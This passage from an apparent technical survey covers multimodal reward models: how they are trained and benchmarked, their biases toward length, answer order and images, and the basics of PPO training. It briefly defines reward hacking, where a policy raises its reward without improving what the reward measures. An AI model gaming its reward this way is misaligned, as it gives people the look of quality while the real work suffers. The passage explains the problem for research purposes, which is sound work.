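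Finally, a reward model imitates the source of its labels, which is often another model. For their newly collected data, Zang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare answers to general and document questions, and used programs to check answers to mathematics questions. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained Skywork-VL Reward on about 190,000 pairs, about 70 percent of which included images. Human annotators compared answers to science and mathematics problems for about 50,000 of the pairs, but GPT-4o or other models labelled many of the rest. The team also had GPT-4o rewrite chosen answers that an early version of the reward model had scored poorly.

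### Writing a critique before the score

The annotators of MM-RLHF wrote a reason for every judgement, but the pairwise loss doesn't use them. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a reward model, MM-RLHF-Reward, that takes an image, a question and one answer, and first writes a critique of the answer. A reward head then takes the question, answer and critique, and outputs a score.

They trained both parts at once by adding two losses. One is the ordinary next-token loss from fine-tuning, with the critique as the target text. The other is the pairwise loss, where each score now also depends on a critique $c$:

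$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t}\log \pi(c_t\mid x,y,c_{<t})\;-\;\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,c_w)-r(x,y_l,c_l)\big)$$

During training, the reward head takes critiques from the dataset as input because the model's own critiques are poor at first. The annotators' reasons were accurate but brief, so GPT-4o expanded them, with instructions not to add new claims.

Zhang and colleagues used 170 held-out pairs to test what each step contributed. The stricter of their two measures is the share of questions for which the model orders every pair of answers correctly.

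| Version of the reward model | Pairs in the right order | Questions with every pair right | The same, long answers | The same, short answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 75% | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Trained on the annotators' short reasons | 79% | 57% | 80% | 40% |
| Trained on the expanded reasons | 85% | 67% | 100% | 50% |
| The same, given human critiques at test time | 93% | 87% | 100% | 100% |

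Zhang and colleagues describe the gain from the short reasons as 5 points, though their table shows 7. Either figure is very uncertain, because the percentages imply that the test had only 46 questions, so 7 points is three questions. The score-only model's results by category also add up to 26 correct answers, which is 57 percent rather than 50. If that count is right, the short reasons added nothing. The model with expanded reasons did better, with 31 correct answers, and most of the improvement was on long answers. It did slightly worse than the score-only model on short answers and multiple-choice questions.

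In the last row, where the reward head was given a human critique, it ranked nearly everything correctly, so turning a known list of faults into a score seems fairly easy. The hard part is finding the faults, which for most questions means checking the answer against the picture or working through the problem. Safety was an exception. The model ranked all the answers correctly for only one safety question out of six, with or without human critiques.

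This probably overstates how much better critiques would help, for two reasons. First, the people who wrote the critiques had also ranked the answers, and a remark such as "the least accurate of the four" would reveal the ranking. Second, the reward head had trained on critiques derived from human ones, so at test time the human critiques resembled its training data, while the model's own did not.

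Still, other results suggest that a bad critique is worse than none. When Zhang and colleagues sampled several critiques of the same answer and averaged the scores, accuracy fell because an occasional wrong critique skewed the average. Zhang, Yang and colleagues rebuilt the design with reasons written by GPT-4o instead of people. Their version scored 62.8 percent on VL-RewardBench, while a model that only gave scores reached 75.6 percent on the same data. They concluded that the approach depends on human critiques and would therefore be hard to scale.

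### Judges that compare two answers

A generative judge receives the image, the question and two answers, and writes its verdict as text, such as "1" or "2", instead of using a reward head. Builders can fine-tune it with the annotator's choice as the target token. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that this training raised a general vision-language model's average on VL-RewardBench from 53.1 percent, barely above chance, to 73.1 percent. Training the judge to write out its reasoning first, using examples from GPT-4o, gave only 64.1 percent.

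Reinforcement learning can train the judge's reasoning without examples to copy. In *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), the judge writes eight analyses of each pair. An analysis earns one point for following the required format and another if its verdict matches the annotator's choice. The training algorithm, GRPO, then makes the analyses that scored above the average of the eight more likely, and the others less likely. Because verdicts are checked against the annotator's choice, training the judge needs no additional reward model.

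Because there are only two possible verdicts, a reward model that misreads the picture will still choose the correct one about half the time and receive the full reward. It may also argue for one answer and then choose the other. *R1-Reward* (2025) adds a reward for consistency between the reasoning and the verdict, and limits the extreme updates that had made training unstable.

Judges can also be sensitive to the order of the answers. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that R1-Reward's original evaluation always put the better answer first, so a judge that always wrote "1" would have got everything right. When they retested the released model, it averaged 46.6 percent on VL-RewardBench, compared with the published 71.4. Order may not explain the whole difference, because the model often got stuck repeating itself and some of its verdicts were unreadable. Zhang, Yang and colleagues used the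 published figures to compare the designs, so the advantages they report for this judge on safety and coding are doubtful.

*MSRL* makes a fairer comparison by training a scalar reward model and a generative judge on the same image preferences. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, the judge averaged 66.6 percent on VL-RewardBench and the scalar model 64.3 percent. With a 4-billion-parameter base model, the scalar model did slightly better, averaging 61.2 percent to the judge's 60.5. The choice between the two seems to matter less than what else goes into training.

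### Learning preferences from text first

Much of what people want from an answer, such as relevance, clarity and consistency, doesn't depend on images, so a reward model can learn it from the hundreds of thousands of text-only comparisons available. In *RoVRM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2024) trained a scalar reward model first on text preferences, then on image preferences with a caption in place of each picture, and finally on image preferences with the pictures themselves. The captions allowed the model to train on questions about images before it had to process the images.

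They took about 20,000 text pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of more than 340,000. To choose them, they briefly trained a reward model on a small sample, then calculated how training on each candidate pair would change the model's parameters. They kept the pairs whose effect was closest to that of the captioned pairs. Using 40,000 text pairs gave worse results than using 20,000.

Wang, Gan and colleagues then had the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 write eight answers to each question and used a reward model to pick one. On LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 scores the answers, single answers from LLaVA-1.5 scored 66.7. Answers picked by a reward model trained only on 83,000 image pairs scored 73.6, and those picked by RoVRM scored 82.0. On the 96 questions that Sun and colleagues wrote to provoke hallucination, the share of answers containing a hallucination fell from 55.0 percent to 47.9 percent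 with the reward model trained only on image pairs and to 40.6 percent with RoVRM. Human evaluators also preferred RoVRM's results on LLaVA-Bench, by 27 questions to 12 with 21 ties.

Leaving out the text step lowered the LLaVA-Bench score by 10.7 points, and leaving out the captions lowered it by 4.0. After the text step, 5,000 image pairs gave results comparable to those of the ordinary reward model with all 83,000. At the 30 cents that Sun and colleagues paid for each comparison, 5,000 pairs would cost $1,500 and 83,000 would cost about $25,000, although models labelled the 83,000 pairs here. Image preferences were still necessary, since a reward model trained without any did worse, especially when a policy was trained against it.

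Wang, Huo and colleagues applied the same three steps to a generative judge, with much more text. After fine-tuning on 40,000 text examples with written reasons, the judge trained by reinforcement learning on 400,000 text comparisons, then 20,000 captioned ones, then 20,000 with the original images or videos. Between the captioned and original-image steps, it learned to connect captions with images. It wrote several analyses of each captioned example, and a filter kept only those that agreed with the majority verdict. The judge then trained on the most confident of these. It received the image as input and had to produce the caption as part of its output, so the final judge describes the image before comparing the answers.

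With the 8-billion-parameter model, this raised the average on VL-RewardBench from 66.6 to 75.9 percent and the score on Multimodal RewardBench from 76.2 to 80.5. Without the text stage, the VL-RewardBench average was 68.8. Without the final stage on images, it was 72.6, still well above that of the judge trained only on image preferences. That version still depended on image data, though, because its captioned examples kept the labels of the original image preferences.

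It is unclear exactly what carries over from text. The larger judge improved most on general questions (from 57.2 to 75.4 percent) and only a little on hallucinations (from 74.5 to 78.2). The 4-billion-parameter judge improved more on hallucinations, where its score rose from 65.4 to 80.5 percent, than on general questions, where it rose from 56.6 to 62.4.

### Using captions to check labels

Captions also let text-only reward models help label preference pairs. In *From Captions to Rewards (CAREVL)*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to compare pairs of answers given the image. Five text-only reward models then judged the same pairs using a caption instead. Dai and colleagues trusted a label if at least four of the five models chose the same answer as GPT-4o. They fine-tuned a generative judge on 60,000 of the pairs with trusted labels.

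They also used 15,000 doubtful pairs. They kept GPT-4o's label if the text models were split, and took the majority's label if at least four of the text models disagreed with GPT-4o. The fine-tuned judge wrote about ten verdicts with explanations for each pair, and another model graded them. The best explanation that reached the accepted verdict became the chosen example for DPO, and all the others became rejected examples, including weaker explanations of that verdict.

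A judge built on Qwen2-VL-7B improved from 28.3 to 67.8 percent accuracy on VL-RewardBench's pairs. It started below chance, so much of the gain may come from learning how to do the task at all. Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's labels without the caption check raised accuracy to only 49.8 percent. Adding the check raised it to 54.3 percent, and DPO on the doubtful pairs accounted for most of the remaining gain. DPO helped much less when the rejected examples were just randomly chosen wrong verdicts, reaching 54.9 percent.

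On reasoning questions, the judge improved only from 51.1 to 56.3 percent. Dai and colleagues suspect that short captions leave out what a text model needs to check a chart or a geometry problem, so few such pairs passed the filter. The caption check is therefore weakest on questions that human annotators also find slow and difficult.

### Cleaning existing datasets

Hundreds of thousands of image preferences are now public, but adding them to good data can make a reward model worse. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues first trained a reward model on 470,000 pairs of their own, and it reached 79.4 percent accuracy over three benchmarks combined. When they added five public datasets as they were, doubling the total to 942,000 pairs, accuracy fell to 75.5 percent.

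They built their own pairs to avoid the shortcuts that scalar models learn. In most of the 337,000 single-image pairs, one model wrote both answers, as in the exam and maths pairs of Multimodal RewardBench. GPT-5.2 scored the answers using a reference answer, first side by side and then one at a time, and they kept a pair only if both methods scored the same answer higher. Scoring the answers separately lowers the risk that their order decided the label.

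The other 133,000 pairs came from existing human votes on which of two generated pictures better fits a description. *Omni-Reward* had used such votes by giving the reward model a picture as the prompt and the description as the answer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues instead show the reward model both pictures and have it score two sentences, "Image 1 is better than Image 2" and the reverse. With 50,000 votes, their method gave 63.1 percent accuracy, compared with 53.0 percent for the older one.

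To clean the public datasets, they alternated between training the reward model and using it to check labels:

1. Several reward models score each pair. Among the pairs where they favour the rejected answer on balance, the half with the strongest disagreement have their labels reversed.
2. The newest reward model scores every pair, and those where it agrees with the label stay in the dataset.
3. Several vision-language models judge the remaining pairs twice, with the answers in both orders. The majority decides the label, and ties are dropped.

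Two rounds of this left 929,000 pairs, only 13,000 fewer than before, so the cleaning must have worked mainly by changing labels. Accuracy rose to 80.5 percent, 5 points higher than with the uncleaned data. Most of that gain came from undoing the harm done by adding uncleaned pairs, since accuracy with the original 470,000 pairs alone was only 1.1 points lower.

This method treats a label as suspect when models disagree with it, but some of the labels came from people, including the careful human rankings in MM-RLHF, one of the five datasets. On MM-RLHF's own 170 test pairs, accuracy fell from 92.9 percent with the uncleaned data to 89.4 percent after cleaning. That is a difference of six pairs and could be chance. A drop would also be expected if cleaning had reversed some human judgements that the models could not make themselves.

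### What a reward model costs to train and run

Cheaper labels shift some of the expense to computing. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained on 64 processors with 64 gigabytes of memory each. A single pass over 929,000 pairs requires processing nearly 1.9 million answers, each with its image or images. Reinforcement learning for a judge takes more computation because the judge has to generate text. In *MSRL*, one pass over the data requires about 3.5 million texts, with eight analyses for each of 440,000 examples.

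Preparing the data adds to the computation. RoVRM's selection method has to calculate a parameter change for every candidate pair. CAREVL uses five text models to score both answers in 75,000 pairs, which requires 750,000 scores, some from a model with 70 billion parameters. It also needs the captions and GPT-4o's verdicts.

The reward model then takes up memory while the policy trains. Zang and colleagues used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that needs four models: the policy, the frozen reference model, the reward model, and a value model that estimates the expected reward. At 7 billion parameters each and two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take up 56 gigabytes. The policy and the value model each need several times the memory of their weights on top of that, because both are being trained.

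Finally, the reward model has to score every answer that the policy samples. RoVRM's reinforcement learning used 50,000 prompts. If the policy sampled eight answers to each, a scalar model would have to produce 400,000 scores, and a model that writes critiques would also have to generate 400,000 short texts. A judge that compares every answer with every other would need 28 comparisons per prompt, or 1.4 million in total, and twice as many if it compared each pair in both orders. ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL reduces the number of comparisons by having its judge compare each answer with a reference answer, but this requires a supply of reference answers.

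Taking a majority vote over 16 verdicts raised the accuracy of *MSRL*'s judge on VL-RewardBench from 75.9 to 77.5 percent, but used roughly 16 times as much compute per comparison. Zhang, Yang and colleagues chose a scalar head for BaseReward largely because it is simpler to use and needs less compute during reinforcement learning.

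## Testing whether reward models agree with people

A benchmark for reward models consists of preference pairs that the model did not train on, with labels that the benchmark's builders trust. In the parked motorcycle example, a scalar reward model is right if it scores the answer that nobody is riding above the answer that the rider is a woman. A generative judge is right if it picks the first answer. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model is right, and guessing gives 50 percent on average. Published scores depend heavily on the testing procedure, as R1-Reward's much lower score on retesting showed.

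If a question has several ranked answers, builders can also use the stricter score from MM-RLHF, which counts a question as correct only if the model orders every pair of its answers correctly. With four answers, random scores would do this once in 24 tries. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 ordered 68 percent of the pairs in MM-RLHF-RewardBench correctly, but got every pair right for only 41 percent of the questions. Easy comparisons between the best and worst answers can raise ordinary accuracy, so the stricter score shows whether a model can also separate answers of similar quality.

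### What the four benchmarks contain

*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,250 pairs: 749 about hallucinations, 318 about reasoning and 183 about general questions. The hallucination and general pairs came from existing data, including human corrections in RLHF-V, votes from WildVision and labels by GPT-4V. Four small vision-language models judged each pair three times, and Li and colleagues kept only the 3,785 pairs that every model got wrong at least twice. Graduate students then removed pairs with wrong or ambiguous labels, which left 932. For the reasoning pairs, GPT-4o drafted the labels and the students checked them against known correct answers.

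This selection explains why some models score far below chance. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four small models, scored 28.3 percent overall and 19.1 percent on hallucinations. Dai and colleagues' caption-checked judge started from the same model, so part of its 40-point improvement came from reversing the low score that the selection had caused. When Li and colleagues instead drew pairs at random, with the same mix of tasks, Gemini models scored above 95 percent. A score on VL-RewardBench therefore doesn't estimate how often a reward model would be wrong on ordinary answers.

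Multimodal RewardBench has 5,211 pairs in six areas. Experts judged the general, knowledge and mathematics answers, and the other labels came from existing answer keys. Yasunaga and colleagues could not publish 500 pairs about hateful memes because of the licence on the images, so other teams test on the remaining 4,711.

MM-RLHF-RewardBench is much smaller, with 170 pairs. Zhang and colleagues sampled questions from each category of their own dataset and used the annotators' rankings to form the pairs. The test therefore shares its annotators and answer-writing models with the MM-RLHF training data.

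*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) is the newest of the four. It has 4,000 pairs, three quarters of which concern models that generate or edit images. The other 1,000 compare answers to visual reasoning problems, some with sketches alongside the text. In each of these, three annotators agreed that the better answer was correct and soundly reasoned. The worse answer was either wrong or reached the right result through reasoning that all three considered seriously flawed.

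None of these benchmarks has a good measure of human accuracy. Hu and colleagues put it above 90 percent, based on how often annotators agreed about the image-generation and editing pairs (95.6 percent, excluding ties). But they had already removed pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed or had no clear preference, keeping about half of the original set, so the figure only measures agreement on pairs selected partly for agreement. On a sample of 100 pairs from VL-RewardBench, annotators' agreement averaged 0.70 on Cohen's kappa. Two of Yasunaga and colleagues' experts agreed about 83 percent of the time on whether an answer was correct. A reward model that scored 95 percent on those questions would therefore agree with the majority label more often than the experts agreed with one another.

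| Benchmark | Pairs | Source of labels | Leading scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 1,250 | Existing labels and GPT-4o drafts, checked by graduate students | BaseReward 82.2% (2025), DT2IT-MRM 83.5% (2026) |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 5,211, of which 4,711 public | Experts and answer keys | Skywork-VL Reward 74.4% (2025 model), DT2IT-MRM 79.3% and Gemini 3 Pro about 88% (2026 tests) |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 170 | Human rankings | BaseReward 91.8% (2025), DT2IT-MRM 91.2% (2026) |
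| Multimodal RewardBench 2, reasoning only | 1,000 | Unanimous judgements and known answers | Gemini 3 Pro 79.5% (2025) |

The 2026 scores are from March and April, and developers have since released stronger general models. The 88 percent figure for Gemini 3 Pro is recalculated from its results by category because of how papers compute averages.

### Which differences are large enough to matter

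If a reward model has a true accuracy of $p$ and the benchmark has $n$ independent pairs, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 80 percent on 170 pairs has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points, so scores from about 74 to 86 percent would be unsurprising. The standard error of the difference between two such models is about 4.3 points if their mistakes are unrelated, so a gap would need to be around 8 or 9 points to be convincing. The 170 pairs also come from only 46 questions, and a model that misreads one picture may get several pairs wrong at once. In the extreme case, where a model gets either all or none of the pairs for each question right, the standard error of a single score would be 5.9 points.

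BaseReward and the two versions of DT2IT-MRM are therefore effectively tied at the top of the MM-RLHF-RewardBench ranking, with 156, 155 and 152 pairs right. BaseReward's leads of 10 points over MM-RLHF-Reward, the critique-writing model, and 24 points over GPT-5.2 are probably real. Oddly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82 percent, 14 points more than the newer GPT-5.2, a gap that also looks too large to be chance.

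The larger benchmarks allow finer comparisons. At 80 percent accuracy, the standard error is 1.1 points for VL-RewardBench and 0.6 points for the public part of Multimodal RewardBench. DT2IT-MRM's 1.3-point lead over BaseReward on VL-RewardBench could be chance, but its 4.9-point lead over Skywork-VL Reward on Multimodal RewardBench is too large to be chance.

The averaging method can also change a ranking. Three fifths of VL-RewardBench's pairs are about hallucinations, so Li and colleagues recommend averaging the three categories equally. By that measure, InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward leads Skywork-VL Reward by 70.0 to 69.0 percent, but when every pair counts equally, Skywork-VL Reward leads by 73.1 to 65.8 percent.

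On Multimodal RewardBench, *MSRL* reports the unweighted average of four category scores, while most other papers count every pair equally, so GPT-4o scores 74.9 percent in one paper and 70.8 in another. Wang, Huo and colleagues list Gemini 3 Pro at 91.1 percent and their own 8-billion-parameter judge at 80.5. Weighting their categories by the number of pairs lowers these scores to about 88 and 75 percent, which moves the judge from ahead of DT2IT-MRM to behind it.

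Sampling error also can't explain some disagreements between papers about the same model. *MSRL* lists an average of 70.8 percent on VL-RewardBench for UnifiedReward, an open reward model for images and video, but took that figure from earlier work. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested the released model and got 58.8 percent. They also point out that BaseReward's category scores on VL-RewardBench imply a total of about 86 percent, while its reported total is 82. Nobody outside the team can check because the model is not public.

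### What reward models get wrong

In 59 percent of the VL-RewardBench pairs that annotators tagged with a type of error, the error is about whether an object is in the picture. GPT-4o-mini chose the wrong answer in 68 percent of these, and Qwen2-VL-7B was wrong in 81 percent of the pairs about recognising things such as text or scenes. The average error rate on reasoning was only 42 percent, and Li and colleagues concluded that perception is the main weakness. But they selected the perception pairs because small models failed on them, and did not select the reasoning pairs this way, so the 81 percent error rate mostly reflects that selection.

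Multimodal RewardBench has no such filter, and scores on it fall in the opposite order. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 87 percent on its short visual questions, 68 percent on mathematics and 62 percent on code. The short questions may be unusually easy because each wrong answer is just an incorrect option or number. By 2026, DT2IT-MRM had reached 91 percent on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, so specialised training can overcome much of the difficulty that the filter selected for.

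Progress on reasoning and code has been uneven. DT2IT-MRM scores 87 percent on mathematics in Multimodal RewardBench but 53 percent on code, barely above guessing. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute the low code score to a lack of code in their training pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has no special training as a judge, scores 71 percent on code.

An answer can also be correct but badly reasoned. Among text-only answers in Multimodal RewardBench 2, Gemini 3 Pro picked the better of two answers 82 percent of the time when the worse one was wrong, and 75 percent when it was correct but badly reasoned. GPT-4o scored about 56 percent in both cases. Hu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is no longer suitable for evaluating leading multimodal models. This also casts doubt on the many preference datasets that rely on its labels for hard reasoning questions.

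Safety scores depend largely on what the test covers. The original safety part of Multimodal RewardBench covered social bias and hateful memes. The best of the 2024 models judged 61 percent of the meme pairs correctly. The licence kept those pairs out of the public version, so later "safety" scores cover only bias. GPT-5.2 scores 99.8 percent on the bias pairs but 59 percent on the safety pairs in MM-RLHF-RewardBench, and although there are only about 32 of the latter, the gap is far too large to be chance.

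General-purpose models have made little progress at judging long descriptions and open-ended replies. On Multimodal RewardBench, GPT-5.2 identified the correct long answer 61 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for GPT-4o. When both answers were correct or both were wrong, GPT-5.2 matched people's preference 58 percent of the time and GPT-4o 69 percent. DT2IT-MRM did better on both tests, with 80 and 72 percent. Gemini 3 Pro shows the same weakness on VL-RewardBench, where it scored 87 percent on reasoning but 55 percent on general questions. Even with the improved instructions, Yasunaga and colleagues found that experts disagreed on about a quarter of their comparisons between long answers, so the labels may account for some of the shortfall on Multimodal RewardBench.

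### Length, order and pictures

To keep models from scoring well just by preferring longer answers, Li and colleagues paired reasoning answers in VL-RewardBench only if their word counts differed by less than 10 percent. Across the whole benchmark, the better answer is longer about as often as it is shorter, so a model that always chose the longer answer would score about 50 percent.

Balancing a benchmark so that the better answer is longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half stops a preference for length from raising the score, but the overall score can still hide that bias. Suppose a judge is right 90 percent of the time when the better answer is longer and 50 percent of the time when it is shorter. Its overall accuracy would be 70 percent, and a policy trained on its verdicts would still learn to write longer answers. Testers have to report accuracy separately for the two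 groups to detect the bias.

Hu and colleagues found that models judging pairs of reasoning answers favoured answers with sketches, whether or not the sketches helped. When one answer contained images and the other was only text, GPT-5 chose correctly 88 percent of the time if the better answer had the images, but only 39 percent of the time if the better answer was the text. On pairs where the worse answer had faulty reasoning, the same change lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 93 to 10 percent, and even Gemini 3 Pro's from 85 to 67 percent.

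Answer order is easier to control. Multimodal RewardBench 2 presents each pair in both orders and counts both verdicts, so a judge that always picks the first answer gets half the verdicts right. In VL-RewardBench, judges see each pair five times in random order, and the majority verdict counts. Scalar reward models avoid order effects because they score each answer separately.

Taking the majority of repeated votes reduces random errors but can make consistent ones more likely. If a judge has a 40 percent chance of being right about a pair each time, the majority of five votes is right only 32 percent of the time. This may be why Qwen2-VL-72B, which was wrong on most of VL-RewardBench, lost 1.7 points when Li and colleagues increased the number of votes from one to five. GPT-4o, which was usually right, gained 2.4 points from seven votes.

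### Judging without looking at the image

The most basic shortcut for a multimodal reward model is to ignore the picture and choose the answer that reads better. Rerunning the benchmark without the images tests for this directly. On pairs that depend on the picture, the accuracy of a reward model that had been using it should fall to about 50 percent, and any accuracy above that must come from the text. A stricter test is to replace the image with one that makes the other answer correct, because a model that ignores images would still score the same answer higher. For the example above, the new image could be a photograph of someone riding the motorcycle.

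No experiment is needed to see that some benchmark pairs are poor tests of vision. In the 508 bias pairs of Multimodal RewardBench, the right answer is always "unclear", so a judge could get them all right without seeing the photographs. In the 300 pairs about LaTeX code, the better answer is always the original source and the worse one always comes from a model, so a judge might be able to tell them apart by coding style alone. VL-RewardBench takes some pairs from POVID, a dataset that creates rejected answers by inserting errors into good descriptions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues warn that reward models can learn to recognise the pattern of such edits.

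Training results also suggest that text plays a large role. *MSRL*'s judge improved on VL-RewardBench mainly through training on text-only comparisons. Wang, Huo and colleagues interpret this as reasoning skill that carries over to images. That is plausible, since a judge that weighs evidence more carefully should also make better use of what it sees. But the score would also rise if the judge got better at recognising text that merely sounds right, and accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

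### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar data

Zhang and colleagues tested LLaVA-Critic, an open vision-language model fine-tuned to judge answers, on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. It got 45 percent of the pairs right when it scored answers one at a time and 35 percent when it compared them, while GPT-4o got 74 percent. They suspected that LLaVA-Critic transferred poorly because it had overfitted to its training data, which was mostly conversations and everyday photographs. Consistent with this, when comparing answers it did better on long answers (54 percent) than on multiple-choice questions (23 percent).

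Unfamiliar questions can't fully explain the low scores, however, because a model that knew nothing about them would guess and score about 50 percent. Results as low as 23 percent probably include ties or unreadable verdicts that were counted as errors. The original finding is also too uncertain to rely on. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran LLaVA-Critic on the same benchmark in 2026, it scored 74 percent, and they list GPT-4o at 58 percent, which reverses the original order. LLaVA-Critic still scored higher on long answers (81 percent) than on multiple-choice questions (67 percent), but with about 40 pairs in each group, that gap could be chance.

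The same 2026 paper has better evidence of poor transfer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained one reward model on 50,000 pairs from MM-RLHF and another on 50,000 of their own pairs:

| Training data | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF | 94.7% | 75.7% | 51.2% |
| Their own pairs | 77.1% | 78.0% | 75.9% |

The first model would top the ranking on MM-RLHF-RewardBench but does no better than guessing on VL-RewardBench. Bad labels are an unlikely cause, since careful human annotators labelled its training data. It may have learned to recognise the few models that wrote the answers in that data, which would help only on the benchmark where the same models appear.

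DT2IT-MRM's own scores need similar care, because adding some 459,000 training pairs improved the model only on benchmarks related to those pairs. Of the five public datasets in its training data, four also supplied pairs for VL-RewardBench, and the fifth is MM-RLHF. The team removed overlapping examples, but the rest still come from the same sources. The first round of additions brought in three of VL-RewardBench's sources, and accuracy on that benchmark rose from 79.1 to 82.1 percent. The second round added MM-RLHF, and accuracy on MM-RLHF-RewardBench rose from 82.4 to 89.4 percent. On Multimodal RewardBench, which draws on none of the five datasets, accuracy was 79.3 percent both before the additions and after the two rounds.

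Reward models can also become outdated as the systems they judge improve. On the text-only answers in Multimodal RewardBench 2's reasoning task, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 53.7 percent. UnifiedReward, which adds preference training to that model, scores only 55.1 percent, while GPT-5 scores 83.8 percent without such training. Hu and colleagues suggest that several reward models do poorly because they were trained on the output of earlier, weaker systems.

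### Whether accuracy predicts a better-trained model

Developers care about these scores because they hope a more accurate reward model will produce a better policy. The usual check is best-of-N selection, where a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Li and colleagues had six judge models choose among eight answers to each question in MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level exam questions. With GPT-4o as the judge, the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision-7B rose from 35.7 to 52.5 percent. Judges that were more accurate on VL-RewardBench tended to produce larger gains, with a correlation of 0.91 for LLaVA-OneVision-7B and 0.95 for Qwen2-VL-7B. Hu and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 in a similar experiment with seven judges.

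With only six judges, though, a measured correlation of 0.91 is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.99. The judges also ranged from weak to very strong. A strong judge can solve an exam question itself and pick the matching answer, so almost any test of general ability might have predicted the result. Unlike training, selection also leaves the policy unchanged.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues compared selection with training. They used three reward models to pick the best of four answers from LLaVA-OneVision-7B, and separately to build preference pairs on which they trained the same model with DPO. GPT-based judges scored the results on two sets of open-ended questions, LLaVA-Bench and LLaVA-Wilder:

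| Reward model | Accuracy on VL-RewardBench | LLaVA-Bench, best of four | LLaVA-Bench, after DPO | LLaVA-Wilder, best of four | LLaVA-Wilder, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.6 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 60.9 |
| InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward | 65.8% | 75.6 | 82.5 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 73.1% | 79.4 | 80.6 | 73.1 | 63.1 |
| DT2IT-MRM | 83.5% | 86.6 | 84.6 | 75.0 | 73.3 |

The most accurate reward model gave the best results both for selecting answers and for training a policy. Of the other two, Skywork-VL Reward was clearly better at selecting answers but produced the weaker policy. The same reversal appeared on the 96 questions that Sun and colleagues wrote to provoke hallucination, where its policy scored 3.04 and the other model's scored 3.11. The gaps between these two policies are small enough to be chance, but Skywork-VL Reward's large advantage in selection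 did not carry over to training.

The equal-weight average on VL-RewardBench would have predicted the order of those two, but by only one point. The gap was wider on general questions, the category most like these conversations (84.7 percent against 66.0). Yet DT2IT-MRM produced the best policy despite scoring only 63.0 percent on general questions. Three reward models are too few to establish which part of a benchmark matters for training.

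A more accurate reward model can also fail to improve training if the answers it ranks are poor. Zhang and colleagues had LLaVA-OneVision-7B write eight answers to each question, ranked them with different reward models and trained on the resulting pairs. Better reward models brought only marginal gains, far smaller than those from the human-labelled MM-RLHF pairs. However, the human-labelled pairs had an advantage because they contained answers from much stronger models. On some hard multiple-choice questions, all eight of LLaVA-OneVision's answers were wrong, so even a perfect reward model had no correct answer to prefer.

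## Reinforcement learning against a reward, and how models exploit it

Reinforcement learning changes the policy, unlike picking the best of several answers. The policy writes new answers, a reward model or a formula scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This also increases the influence of the reward's mistakes, such as scoring answers higher for being long. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure, or while making it worse.

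### The objective and the training loop

Training maximises the reward minus the KL penalty, averaged over prompts and the policy's own answers:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The dataset $D$ needs only prompts with their images, because the policy generates the answers and the reward model scores them.

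Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes the training loop:

1. The policy samples answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each complete answer.
3. The frozen reference model computes how probable it finds the same answers, which gives the KL penalty.
4. The algorithm uses the scores and the penalty to adjust the policy's parameters, and the loop starts again with new prompts.

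The adjustment depends on the advantage, which measures how much higher an answer's reward was than expected. The answer's tokens become more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the effect. PPO and GRPO, the two most common algorithms, differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward.

### PPO and its four models

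Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a value model alongside the policy. At each token, the value model takes the prompt and the answer so far and predicts the reward the finished answer will get. In the simplest version, which Sun and colleagues used for LLaVA-RLHF, the advantage of a token is the reward that followed minus this prediction.

In the motorcycle example, the answer that nobody is riding gets a reward of 1.2, and the answer that the rider is a woman gets 0.4. If the value model predicts 0.8 before the policy has written anything, then, ignoring the KL penalty, the first token of the good answer has an advantage of 0.4 and the first token of the bad one has an advantage of −0.4. After "The person riding the motorcycle is", the value model might predict only 0.5, because few good answers start that way. The next word, "a", then has an advantage of only −0.1, so training mostly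 penalises the opening words, where the answer went wrong.

PPO usually takes several steps on each batch of answers, so it also limits how much one batch can change the policy. It compares a token's new probability with its probability when the policy sampled the answer. If $\rho$ is the ratio of the two and $A$ is the advantage, PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

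where the clip function keeps $\rho$ between its two limits. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, raising the probability of a good token from 0.10 to 0.12 increases the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. This limit applies only within a batch. Over hundreds of batches the policy can still move a long way, and the KL penalty makes that more expensive.

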